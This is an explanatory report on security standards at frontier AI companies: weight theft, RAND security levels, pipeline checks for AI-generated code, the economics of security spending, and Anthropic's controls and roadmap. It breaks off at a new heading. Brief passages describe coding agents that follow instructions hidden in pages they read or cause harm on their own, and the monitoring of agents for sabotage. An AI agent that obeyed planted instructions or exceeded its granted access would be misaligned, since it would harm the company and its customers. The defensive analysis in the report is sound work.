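# Security engineering standards for AI companies' infrastructure and AI-generated code

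## What AI companies must protect and how they write their software

Security engineering is the practice of building computer systems that keep working as intended while someone tries to break into them, steal from them or misuse them. AI companies, the firms that train or serve large AI models, apply it to their infrastructure and their software. Their infrastructure includes the networks, servers, cloud accounts, build systems and data centers on which they run their software and models. At the leading companies, models now write most of the software. AI-generated code is source code or configuration that a model wrote, whether or not a person reviewed it.

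Engineering standards turn the goal of security into requirements that someone can check. For instance, a standard may require that a second person approve every change to a program, or that nobody can reach a certain server from the open internet. These standards matter most for frontier AI companies because they own what attackers most want. Frontier companies are the few that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

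### The assets

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the nonprofit research organization RAND, describes them as the end product of all the computing power, data and research that go into a model. A thief gets that product without paying for any of it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now older models. RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). A company that serves its own model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this with a stolen copy running in someone else's data center.

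Research secrets are the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for language models released between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That is close to a threefold gain each year, so a rival who steals a few years' worth of techniques saves a great deal of time and hardware. These secrets are harder to guard than weights, which can be kept on a few locked-down servers. Techniques appear in code, documents and chat messages, and anyone who knows them can pass them on in conversation.

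Customer data includes conversations with the model, uploaded documents, contact and payment details, and the keys that customers' programs use to call the model. An attacker can use this data for fraud, extortion or spying, and can use a stolen key to run up charges on a customer's account. Many customers are companies that hand over source code or legal documents, so one theft can expose many organizations.

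Attackers also have reasons to target the training and serving systems themselves. Someone who controls them can use expensive computing power for free, shut the service down, or tamper with a model so that it behaves differently for everyone who uses it. RAND's 2024 study covers only theft of the weights, not tampering or outages, so its scale of protection is of limited use for assessing the security of other assets.

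### The attackers and the five security levels

That scale is still the one commonly used in this field. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined the security level a system needs to probably stop attackers in each class.

| Security level | Attacker it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers, and crude attacks sprayed at everyone |
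| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations to which they give top priority |

The controls range from multifactor login at SL1 to a completely isolated network for stored weights at SL5. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The 32 experts it interviewed largely agreed about the bottom two levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A level must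 also refer to a specific asset. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for research secrets and note that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its secrets at level 2.

The table places insiders at SL3, alongside crime syndicates. A company at SL2 has therefore built no specific defense against its own staff, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Insiders can also cause harm unintentionally. The participants Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated getting research secrets through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, and employees who let details slip in casual conversation or at a conference are among the major risks. An outsider who steals an employee's login has much the same access as the employee.

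Attackers can also get in through a company's software supply chain, which is the outside packages, tools and vendors its software depends on. An attacker who compromises one of these may never need to attack the company directly. RAND's list of routes to the model weights includes the services and equipment a company buys, the outside code it builds into its own, and the suppliers who hold its information.

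A newer risk comes from the company's own AI agents. A coding agent is a model that edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little step-by-step direction, so it needs access that the company would otherwise give only to an employee. The agent may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or document it reads. It may also do something harmful on its own while pursuing a task that an engineer gave it. RAND's 38 routes date from before such agents were common, and none covers an agent that does harm without an attacker behind it. The nearest entry, "prompt-triggered code execution", covers an outsider who gets a model to run code.

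### How a code change reaches customers

A company keeps its programs as text files in a shared repository, which records every change. Suppose an engineer wants to let customers download files they uploaded to a chatbot. The engineer describes the feature to a coding agent, which edits a private copy of the repository, runs the program to see whether the feature works, and corrects its mistakes.

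Suppose also that the agent repeats an error human programmers have made for decades and writes code that opens whatever file name the customer's browser sends. A customer who types in the location of somebody else's file will receive it. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the system should forbid. It is common enough to have its own entry, "path traversal", in CWE, the public catalogue of flaw types. Vulnerabilities can do damage long after a fix exists. RAND notes that the break-in at the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, for which a patch had been available for more than two years.

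Security checks can begin while the agent is still writing code. To test the feature, the agent may need a secret, which is a password, key or token that grants access to a system. If it pastes the secret into the code, everyone who can read the repository can see it, and it stays in the repository's history even after someone deletes the line. A scanner can catch the secret before the code leaves the engineer's machine. The company can also apply least privilege, which means giving each person, program or agent only the access its task needs. Here, the agent would get a key that opens only a test folder of invented files, so a leaked key would not expose real data.

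The agent then submits the change for review. A reviewer sees which lines the change adds and removes, and can approve it, reject it or ask for corrections. Companies can set the repository to block unapproved changes. A careful reviewer would ask where the file name comes from, though people disagree about how much code reviewers can read carefully at current volumes.

Automated tests run at about the same time, and most check that a program does what it should. A test of the download feature would upload a file, request it back and pass despite the flaw, because it never requests another customer's file. Static analysis, the automated inspection of code without running it, is more likely to catch the flaw. It traces the file name from the browser to the command that opens the file and warns if the code doesn't check it along the way. Other tools check the outside packages that the change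 adds against lists of known vulnerabilities.

Once the change is approved and passes the tests, it is merged into the main version of the code. The build system then fetches the outside packages and turns everything into software that servers can run. Anyone who controls the build system can insert code that no reviewer saw. Companies can defend against this with provenance, a verifiable record of who or what produced a piece of software, from which source and by which process. The record lets a company reject any software that does not match the source its reviewers approved.

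The last step is deployment to production, the live systems that customers use. A cautious company releases a change to a few servers first and watches for problems. This limits the blast radius, which is the damage that one bad change or one compromised account can do. Much infrastructure now goes through the same steps as code, because engineers define networks, storage and access rights in configuration files kept in the repository. One wrong line in those files can make a private data store public.

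If the download flaw gets through all of this, the design of the infrastructure determines how much an attacker can reach. Segmentation divides a network so that a break-in to one part does not open the others. An attacker who takes over the download service should have no route to the weights. Egress control limits what data may leave a network, where it may go and how fast. It suits weights particularly well because they are large; according to RAND, frontier models are terabytes in size. At ten megabytes per second, one terabyte takes about 28 hours to copy out, which is long enough for someone to notice, while a page describing a research secret takes a fraction of a second.

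### How much of the code AI writes

The newest figures come from Anthropic, which applied to sell shares to the public with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26. *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a brief on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that, according to the amended filing, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed, on average, more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

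The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that Claude's share of the code merged into production rose from the low single digits in February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, to more than 80% by May 2026. Code merged per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the 2024 level. The jump from eight to 45 within a quarter is so large that a change in what Anthropic counts may explain part of it, since the earlier figure covers merged code and the later one covers "contributions". September's percentage may likewise reflect a broader definition as much as a rise, since The Decoder (2026) reported that Anthropic's leadership already put Claude's share above 90% at the time of the 80% figure, once it included scripts and experimental code. September's percentage may also understate the present share. If the 45-fold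 figure covers the same code, an engineer who typed as much by hand as in 2024 would account for only about 2% of the total.

Google's latest figure is from April 2026, when it stated that AI generated 75% of its new code and that engineers approved it (Google, 2026). The figure had been 50% the previous fall and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026), which added that Meta was aiming for similar levels by the middle of the year. Fraga's *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não* (2026) reported that by October Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, considered the percentage no longer relevant at the company, which now tracks productivity and quality.

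OpenAI's figure is the least certain. Its president, Greg Brockman, told a conference in spring 2026 that AI was writing roughly 80% of the company's code and that it was hard to know what share was not AI's work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026). Drecksler, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman says agentic coding tools went from writing 20%*, interpreted the 80% as what coding tools in general had become able to do. Drecksler also reported Brockman's assurance that a human remains responsible for all code that OpenAI merges.

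These percentages all measure volume, mostly of new code. They do not give AI's share of everything that runs in production, which includes years of older code and outside packages. A throwaway script can count for as much as the code that checks passwords, and "approved by engineers" can mean an hour of close reading or a quick click. Volume is also a poor guide to how much work gets done. When Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code, the median answer among 130 of its research staff was that their output had risen about fourfold. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported a much lower share for the work that Claude directs than for the code that it writes. The largest omission for security is that none of the figures measures how many vulnerabilities the code contained or how much of it a person read before it went live.

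AI companies seem to be well ahead of ordinary software firms in using AI to write code, though the available figures allow only a rough comparison because they measure different things. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) set Google's figure beside a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, in which 979 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. Sonar's figure is lower even though it includes code that AI only assisted with, and even though all the respondents already used AI at work.

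More people who aren't software developers are also directing agents. The Next Web reported that use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew twelvefold in under a year among the company's staff outside software development, and that its legal team generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Many of these people have never had to learn what a path traversal flaw is, but their agents need access to company systems just as engineers' agents do.

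Critics argue that AI companies spend too little on protecting what they hold, while the companies call their defenses proportionate and improving. Researchers disagree about whether AI-generated code is less secure than human-written code, and about whether review and automated checks can keep up with the amount AI generates. It is also unsettled which engineering standards would have prevented past failures, and whether the law should require them.

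## The case that AI companies spend too little on security

Critics argue that AI companies would spend too little on security even if everyone running them were competent and well-meaning. The companies hold things that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and their defenses can stop criminals but probably not states. A company that slows down to improve its security falls behind its competitors. Much of the harm from a theft would also fall on outsiders, who have no say in the company's budget.

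### What a thief would gain

Much of the evidence that AI models could be dangerous comes from the companies that build them. Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each said that their most powerful models might help extremists make biological weapons. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a newsletter post from about August 2025, pointed out that these companies must therefore stop extremists both from misusing the models through the companies' own services and from getting the weights.

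A thief who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) reports that Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could misuse AI, removed the safety training from Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Llama 2 is an older model whose weights Meta had published. Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and then led Palisade.

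Some models would not need that treatment. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an undated post from after April 2026 in the newsletter Attack Surface AI, argues that the most dangerous models are probably ones that companies use only internally. These include versions without safeguards, which staff use for testing, and models that researchers have trained to misbehave so that they can study the behavior. According to the post, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may rival those of some of the best-resourced attackers, and a similar jump in biology is plausible within six to twelve months.

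Open models weaken the argument about theft, because the harm from a theft is only what the thief could not have done otherwise, and the best open models, which are free to download, are some months behind the closed ones. Even a few months' lead may matter, though, if a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart (2025) responds to the point about open models with an argument about sabotage, which they leave intact. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want US companies to be able to adopt SL5, the top level on RAND's security scale. If two countries' AI is about equally advanced, Thiergart argues, each has more reason to sabotage the other's training data or models, and a company sabotaged at the wrong moment may never catch up. Stolen research secrets, which can be a few lines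 of code, would also help a saboteur plan the attack.

### Defenses that stop criminals but not states

On RAND's scale, protection against leading state-sponsored groups begins at SL4. Outside estimates have put frontier AI companies at or near SL3 for almost three years.

Most recently, the *Financial Times* reported on December 4, 2026 that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts both companies "at or just below" level three. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) gives the same rating and attributes it to two people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below level three and reports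 that experts are calling for more investment.

| Date | Source | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Ladish | Most companies between SL2 and SL3 | "Informed guess" by a former member of Anthropic's security team |
| May 2025 | Thiergart | Most finishing SL2 and moving to SL3; a few starting on SL4; some much lower | Personal estimate |
| About August 2025 | AI Lab Watch | Google DeepMind at SL2; OpenAI slightly above SL2 | DeepMind's own claim; a guess for OpenAI |
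| After April 2026 | *Closing the AI Security Gap* | Frontier companies broadly at SL3 | No method given |
| December 2026 | Faisal, on the *Financial Times* report | OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 | Security reviews and two unnamed people |

The December figure has the best basis, though the accounts above report it secondhand. The earlier figures are opinions. Thiergart noted that no company publicly states its level. The estimates may not be independent, because people in this small field talk to one another. Still, none of these critics thinks any company could reliably keep out a determined state.

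A single rating also doesn't show how a company's controls differ, since a company can have some measures closer to SL4 and still rate SL3 because of weaknesses elsewhere. *Closing the AI Security Gap* acknowledges that Anthropic has adopted some such measures. For instance, Anthropic lets only approved programs run on certain systems and limits how fast data can leave its network, although SL4 requires hardware to enforce that limit.

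The estimates have risen little even though the companies have grown a lot. One explanation is that the scale ranks defenses by the attackers they stop, and attackers are improving too, so a company could spend more every year and stay at the same level. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between discovering a vulnerability and confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. The post also cites a UK government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, down from eight.

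Ladish used older cases to show what states can do. China stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter after the United States had spent more than $50 billion on its intellectual property. The attackers went after less secure contractors first and used that access to reach others. Chinese hackers also took 22 million records on people who had applied for US security clearances. These cases support the claim that defenses against criminals are not enough to stop states. They also suggest that money alone would not solve the problem, since the US government had both the money and strong reasons to protect those files.

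Ladish concluded that the leading states can break into almost any target, but that doing so is expensive. Finding a flaw that nobody else knows about can cost millions of dollars, and using it risks revealing it. Better security helps even when it can't guarantee safety, because it makes each break-in more expensive for the attacker.

Critics also fault the companies' plans for future security. When AI Lab Watch reviewed their safety policies in 2025, only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights against states. Anthropic promised to do so by the time AI could dramatically accelerate AI progress, but AI Lab Watch did not think it was on track. Google DeepMind planned to go no higher than SL4, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. OpenAI planned to write a stricter standard later, and xAI had announced nothing about future security.

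AI Lab Watch also objected that the standard Anthropic already claimed to meet did not cover insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. That exception probably applies to many people, and in effect to any outsider who hacks one of them. This reading of the policies is more than a year old, and Anthropic has since published a security roadmap with more detail.

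Some critics ask for less than SL5 everywhere at once. *Closing the AI Security Gap* asks companies to list the models they use internally and identify those riskier than their best public model. Those models would need defenses that could stop a leading state-sponsored group. The post also warns against designing the most secure system imaginable without regard for the people who would work in it, because companies would not build it.

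### Why competition discourages spending

An AI company has good reason to protect its weights because they are worth a great deal to it. Ladish thought this might be enough to get companies to SL3, and perhaps some of them to SL4, but not to SL5. RAND estimated that reaching SL5 might take five years of research, and Ladish guessed that it would cost about a third of a company's total budget. A company that spent this much would fall behind those that did not, so each has a reason to hold back even if all of them would prefer that everyone spent it.

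For Anthropic, that third would now be roughly $5 billion a quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin at 11%, which implies costs of about $15 billion. The true share today is probably well below a third, though, because Ladish made his guess when the companies were far smaller, and the cost of guarding the weights need not rise in proportion to spending on computing power.

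Stricter security may set AI companies back more in lost time than in money. According to Thiergart, they could not easily copy some of the practices governments use to protect secrets. Strictly limiting what each employee may know would make research much slower. Government security clearances take too long, and many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens. Housing engineers next to remote data centers in the desert would improve security, but hardly any would agree to move there.

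Anthropic's statements to investors fit this account. According to Mowshowitz, the company says it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed in using AI to build better AI, and it will not slow development on its own. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports the company's warning that models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. However, companies routinely list every risk they can think of in such statements, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how Anthropic will behave.

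The companies' safety policies are better evidence because they set out what each company intends to do. In 2025 AI Lab Watch found that the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all allowed them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones. OpenAI's policy set conditions for doing so, including a promise to remain more protective than that competitor. Even AI Lab Watch, which thought only SL5 would give real assurance of safety, did not want a careful company to adopt it alone, partly because less careful companies would then take the lead.

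Competition also gives companies a reason to spend more on security, since a theft could wipe out the lead they are racing to build. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) makes this point against US companies that justify their speed by the need to stay ahead of China. But the rewards of releasing a better model sooner are much easier to see than the thefts that good security prevents. Customers and investors also can't easily tell which companies are more secure, so they can't reward them for it.

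### Too little for the company or too little for society

"Under-investing" in security can mean two things. A company may spend less than its own interest warrants, which better management could fix. Or it may spend what suits its own interest but less than would be best for society, because other people would bear part of the loss from a security failure. Better management won't fix this second problem, and the company needs an outside incentive to spend more.

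A simple model makes the difference clear. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect a given set of information. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra, L the loss from a successful attack, and z the extra spending. In one version of the model, spending z reduces the attacker's chance of success to

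v/(αz + 1)^β

where α and β measure how much protection the money buys. Each additional dollar buys less protection than the one before. The company wants the lowest possible total of what it spends and what it still expects to lose. It reaches that point when one more dollar of spending would reduce the expected loss by exactly one dollar, which gives the best spending as

z* = ((vαβL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1)/α

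In an example with invented figures, an attack is certain to come, has a 50% chance of succeeding and would cost the company $100 million. Let β be 1 and α be 1 per $1 million, so that the first million dollars spent on security halves the attacker's chance. The company's total expected cost, which is its security spending plus its expected loss, is lowest when it spends √50 − 1 million dollars, or about $6.1 million. If it spent only $3 million, that total would be $15.5 million instead of $13.1 million, so it would be under-investing even if it counted only its own costs.

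Now suppose the theft would also do $1 billion of harm to outsiders. The company's calculation stays the same because the company doesn't pay for that harm. Including everyone's losses raises L to $1.1 billion and the best spending to about $22.5 million.

| | Best for the company | Best for society |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | $6.1 million | $22.5 million |
| Chance that the attack succeeds | 7.1% | 2.1% |
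| Company's expected loss | $7.1 million | $2.1 million |
| Outsiders' expected loss | $70.7 million | $21.3 million |

The extra $16.4 million would spare outsiders an expected loss of about $49 million but save the company only about $5 million, so a company that considers only its own finances won't spend it.

The result changes if the attacker is harder to stop. Suppose halving a state's chance of success takes $100 million instead of $1 million. The first dollar of spending now saves the company only 50 cents, so its best choice is to spend nothing extra, even though the best amount for society is about $135 million. In this case, a sensible company would buy protection against criminals but not against states, which is what the critics say AI companies do.

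The critics' conclusion depends on the harm to outsiders being large compared with the company's own loss. If the same theft would cost the company $10 billion, its own interest would justify spending about $607 million on defending against that state, and the $1 billion of harm to outsiders would add only about $35 million. Relatively large harm to outsiders is plausible if a stolen model could help someone start a pandemic, but much less plausible for stolen research secrets that mainly help a competitor.

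Gordon and Loeb also showed that, for this formula and one other, the best spending is always below 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss a company would expect if it spent nothing extra. When β is 1, the limit is 25%. In the first example, $6.1 million is about 12% of the $50 million expected loss. Counting harm to outsiders raises the limit in dollars, because the percentage then applies to a much larger loss. The percentage limit also depends on the formula. Four years later, Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* disproved the suggestion that 1/e might be a universal limit by constructing a case in which the best spending reaches 50%.

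The model has other limits that matter for AI companies. Gordon and Loeb wrote that they did not intend it for catastrophic losses or for national assets, the cases that most worry the critics. The model treats a 1% chance of losing $1 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $10 million, whereas most people would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe. It also assumes that every dollar buys some protection. But a company that moves its weights to an isolated network spends a lot up front and gets little benefit until the work is finished. Gordon and Loeb also admitted there is no simple way to estimate the probabilities.

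They also assumed that a company's spending does not affect its chance of being attacked. But a state that would accept any leading model may attack the company that is easiest to steal from. Some of a company's spending would then only divert the attacker to a competitor, and companies could even spend more than is useful to society as each tries not to be the easiest target. This complicates the critics' argument but does not refute it. If one stolen model is enough to do the harm, society is only as safe as the least secure company, and that company is still spending too little.

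A company can also choose to consider outsiders, or accept a duty to do so. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with a stated public purpose. Its directors could therefore justify spending to prevent harm that the company would never pay for. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes this legal form as a justification for such spending, but warns that pressure on it may grow once a company sells shares to the public.

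### What is known about budgets and staff

The weakest part of the critics' case is the evidence on spending. Ladish, Thiergart, AI Lab Watch and *Closing the AI Security Gap* do not give a security budget for any AI company. They infer spending from estimates of how well the companies are protected. But a company can spend a lot of money badly, or spend it well and still fail to stop an attack by a state.

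Of these four works, only Ladish's gives figures for a company's security staff. In 2022 Anthropic's security team had two members, both part-time. By February 2024 it had grown to a few dozen, and the company planned to double it soon. The 2024 figure is nearly three years old, and the company has changed a great deal since. The figure also leaves out engineers on other teams who spend part of their time on security.

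There is much more evidence that the companies could afford to spend more on security. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion of it, and has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, and that its current and former staff had sold $6.6 billion of their shares the previous October. It adds that the companies have spent the money they raised mainly on computing power. These sums make it hard to argue that a frontier company can't pay for better security, but they don't show how much it already spends.

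Even a published budget would be hard to interpret. Companies that rent data centers pay for some of their physical security through the rent, and companies may differ on whether the engineers who manage employees' access count as security or infrastructure staff. The budget would also leave out how much security measures slow research, which may be a larger burden than any expense it lists.

The claim that AI companies spend less on security than society needs is better supported than the claim that they neglect their own interest. The first follows from the companies' own warnings about their models and from their not having to pay for most of the harm from a breach, although nobody has a good estimate of the shortfall. The second requires evidence that a company left out protection that would have paid for itself. A breach can provide that evidence if the attackers got in through a gap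 that would have been cheap to close.

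## The companies' case that their security is proportionate and improving

AI companies argue that their defenses suit the dangers of today's models and that they strengthen those defenses as models improve. They don't claim that they can keep out every attacker, and they argue that stopping states would cost more than any one company could bear. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed version of this argument, so it is the best one to test.

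Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes the company's safeguards as "proportional to the identified risks". The company protects its stronger models under a tier called ASL-3, which aims to stop most attackers from stealing their weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, excludes from that aim state-sponsored programs that target the company specifically, about ten other groups with similar resources, and many insiders. It adds that defending against such attackers requires "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". AI Lab Watch objected to the exception for insiders.

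The *Financial Times* reported that state hackers could probably get into Anthropic's systems, which is consistent with what the company had already written. The dispute is over whether a company with such dangerous models should be allowed to stay at that level of security, and for how long.

### Ten controls between a thief and the weights

The ten controls Anthropic lists in the February report work at different points in an attack. Suppose a criminal group sends an engineer a link to a fake login page. Engineers log in with hardware keys tied to the genuine site, so the fake page collects nothing useful. If the group then tries to install malware, the engineer's laptop runs only programs that Anthropic has approved. If the group steals a login and tries it from its own computer, the systems that hold the weights reject the unapproved device. Sensitive operations also fail unless the request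 comes from an approved network location. Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, so a stolen session soon expires.

If the group still gains control of a machine inside the network, segmentation should keep it from reaching more sensitive systems. A second employee must approve any request for access to the weights. Cloud settings block anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter, and limits on outgoing bandwidth make it slow to copy several terabytes. A central system searches activity logs for anything unusual.

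This design makes theft harder because a thief must beat several controls in a row. If four independent controls each failed one time in five, all four would fail only once in 625 attempts. Real controls are not fully independent, because an attacker who takes over an administrator's account may be able to switch off several at once.

The list of protections has also grown. In its early post *Frontier Model Security*, Anthropic said it was still "in the process of implementing" the practices it recommended to others. It later reported that its first ASL-3 protections included bandwidth limits, control over the software on employees' devices and two-person authorization, and predicted that these protections would need fixing.

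Critics reply that a list of controls doesn't show how well they work or how many systems they cover. Anthropic removed some of the text about two-person approval and a whole appendix from the public report, citing public safety. That is a fair reason to withhold details, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to judge one of the most important controls.

A company's list of safeguards can leave out gaps in their coverage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, citing Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, that the filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. The February report, published during that period, listed the filters among Anthropic's current protections.

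### Weakest links and the "leveling up" goal

Anthropic introduced its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals, in February 2026. Its broadest security goal, "Leveling up across the board", is due on July 1, 2027. The company reasons that security is "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link", so it must get many small things right. It has listed improvements across many areas of security and aims to achieve "a strong majority" of them. Together they should make it harder to steal model weights or tamper with training. In October 2026 the company added platform security and the physical security of data centers, because it is building more data centers of its own and running more software directly on physical machines.

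A simple calculation supports the argument. Suppose an attacker has ten separate routes to the weights and tries them all. If each route works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)^10

The table uses invented figures for two attackers, criminals with a 10% chance on each route and a state with a 60% chance.

| Change to the defenses | Criminals get in | State gets in |
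|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 99.99% |
| Close one route completely | 61% | 99.97% |
| Halve the chance on all ten routes | 40% | 97% |
| Close eight routes completely | 19% | 84% |
| Close eight routes and halve the chance on the other two | 10% | 51% |

As Anthropic argues, many modest fixes beat one perfect fix by a wide margin. Critics can answer that isolating a network is more like closing eight routes than one, because most thefts depend on a network connection at some stage. Modest fixes also do little against a state attacker. Even isolation leaves such an attacker a good chance of success until the company has improved the remaining routes too, so the two approaches work best together, and the question is which to do first.

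The goal doesn't fully fit the argument that security depends on the weakest link, because a company that makes most of the improvements on its list may still leave that link in place. The date is also late by Anthropic's own forecast that by early 2027 its models could plausibly do, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by then, but "leveling up" isn't due until mid-2027 and isn't among the examples it gives of goals it expects to meet in time.

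### The delayed study of isolated networks

The roadmap also included "moonshot" projects, ambitious research that might not work. In one, Anthropic would run a very small simulation of how its staff would work under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few permitted channels for remote connections and matching physical protection. The first phase was an inventory of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

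Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of old versions of the roadmap, records the changes to the plan. The first phase was due on May 15, 2026, but on May 5 the company moved the deadline to September 30 to free resources for "leveling up", which it expected to do more for safety. It added that early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

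The choice is defensible. An isolated network finished after the dangerous models arrive provides no protection in the meantime, and the people building it can't fix other weaknesses while they work on it. But the company announced its doubts before finishing the study meant to test them.

By October, Anthropic considered the project broadly successful. It had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to see how much they would reduce productivity. It had examined which systems would take longest to change and begun putting the controls from its inventory into production. It planned to isolate some of its inference systems, which run trained models to answer requests, "in the near future". Inference may be easier to isolate than research because it needs fewer people and less outside software. That would explain why the company doubted isolated networks in May but planned some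 in October.

A second project addressed sabotage, since an attacker who got inside might alter a finished model without stealing it. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic now attaches digital signatures to all its internal model traffic so that the receiving system can detect changes, and it has already found one harmless error this way. The signatures don't prevent theft, because a thief can copy the weights without changing them.

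Critics can point out that Anthropic assesses its own progress. In the May version of the goal, the company promised to simulate matching physical security, but it did not focus on that part and still judged the goal broadly achieved. Its October update also included no figure for lost productivity and no date for the isolated inference systems. The productivity figure matters most because the case against isolating research depends on how much isolation would slow the work.

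### What security costs in products and research

Security restrictions limit the productivity that AI companies get from their own models. Anthropic wrote in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026 such access was routine and made its developers more productive. The company argues that as agents become able to do a whole team's work, withholding access gives up so much productivity that it is better to grant access and limit the damage they can do.

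The best evidence that Anthropic will also give up productivity for security is a hardening campaign that began in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the campaign took priority over other work, including research. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, while product teams stopped developing most new features. By comparison, the whole security team had a few dozen people in early 2024, though not all of the 150 worked on security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

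The company reports that fewer people and automated accounts now have standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. Its computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default, and internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. It also retired old configurations and tightened the isolated environments where its workloads run.

Anthropic also expanded its monitoring of its own agents. In February, a model checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced for more than 90% of employees. It flagged about 10,000 items a week. Other models filtered and summarized these, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. By the end of August, the company had extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other ways its staff use frontier agents. It aims to have central records of all critical AI development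 by January 2027 and to have AI search them for signs of theft, sabotage or misbehaving models.

Anthropic's security improved in 2026, but critics can cite the same August post as evidence that it had first fallen behind. Anthropic started the campaign because it had concluded that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses". It had trained a model that well-resourced attackers would want, and its agents had outgrown its older methods of controlling access. The campaign's results include blocking outgoing traffic by default, which suggests that at least some clusters had lacked this ordinary precaution. The campaign also missed tests that outside organizations ran on Anthropic's models, and some of those tests led to break-ins at real companies.

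Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that in late November Anthropic postponed its next model to develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. A delay costs revenue, so it carries more weight than a statement of intent. However, the new protections are partly meant to stop the model from hacking other people's systems rather than to protect Anthropic's own.

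### Why Anthropic no longer promises to stop states alone

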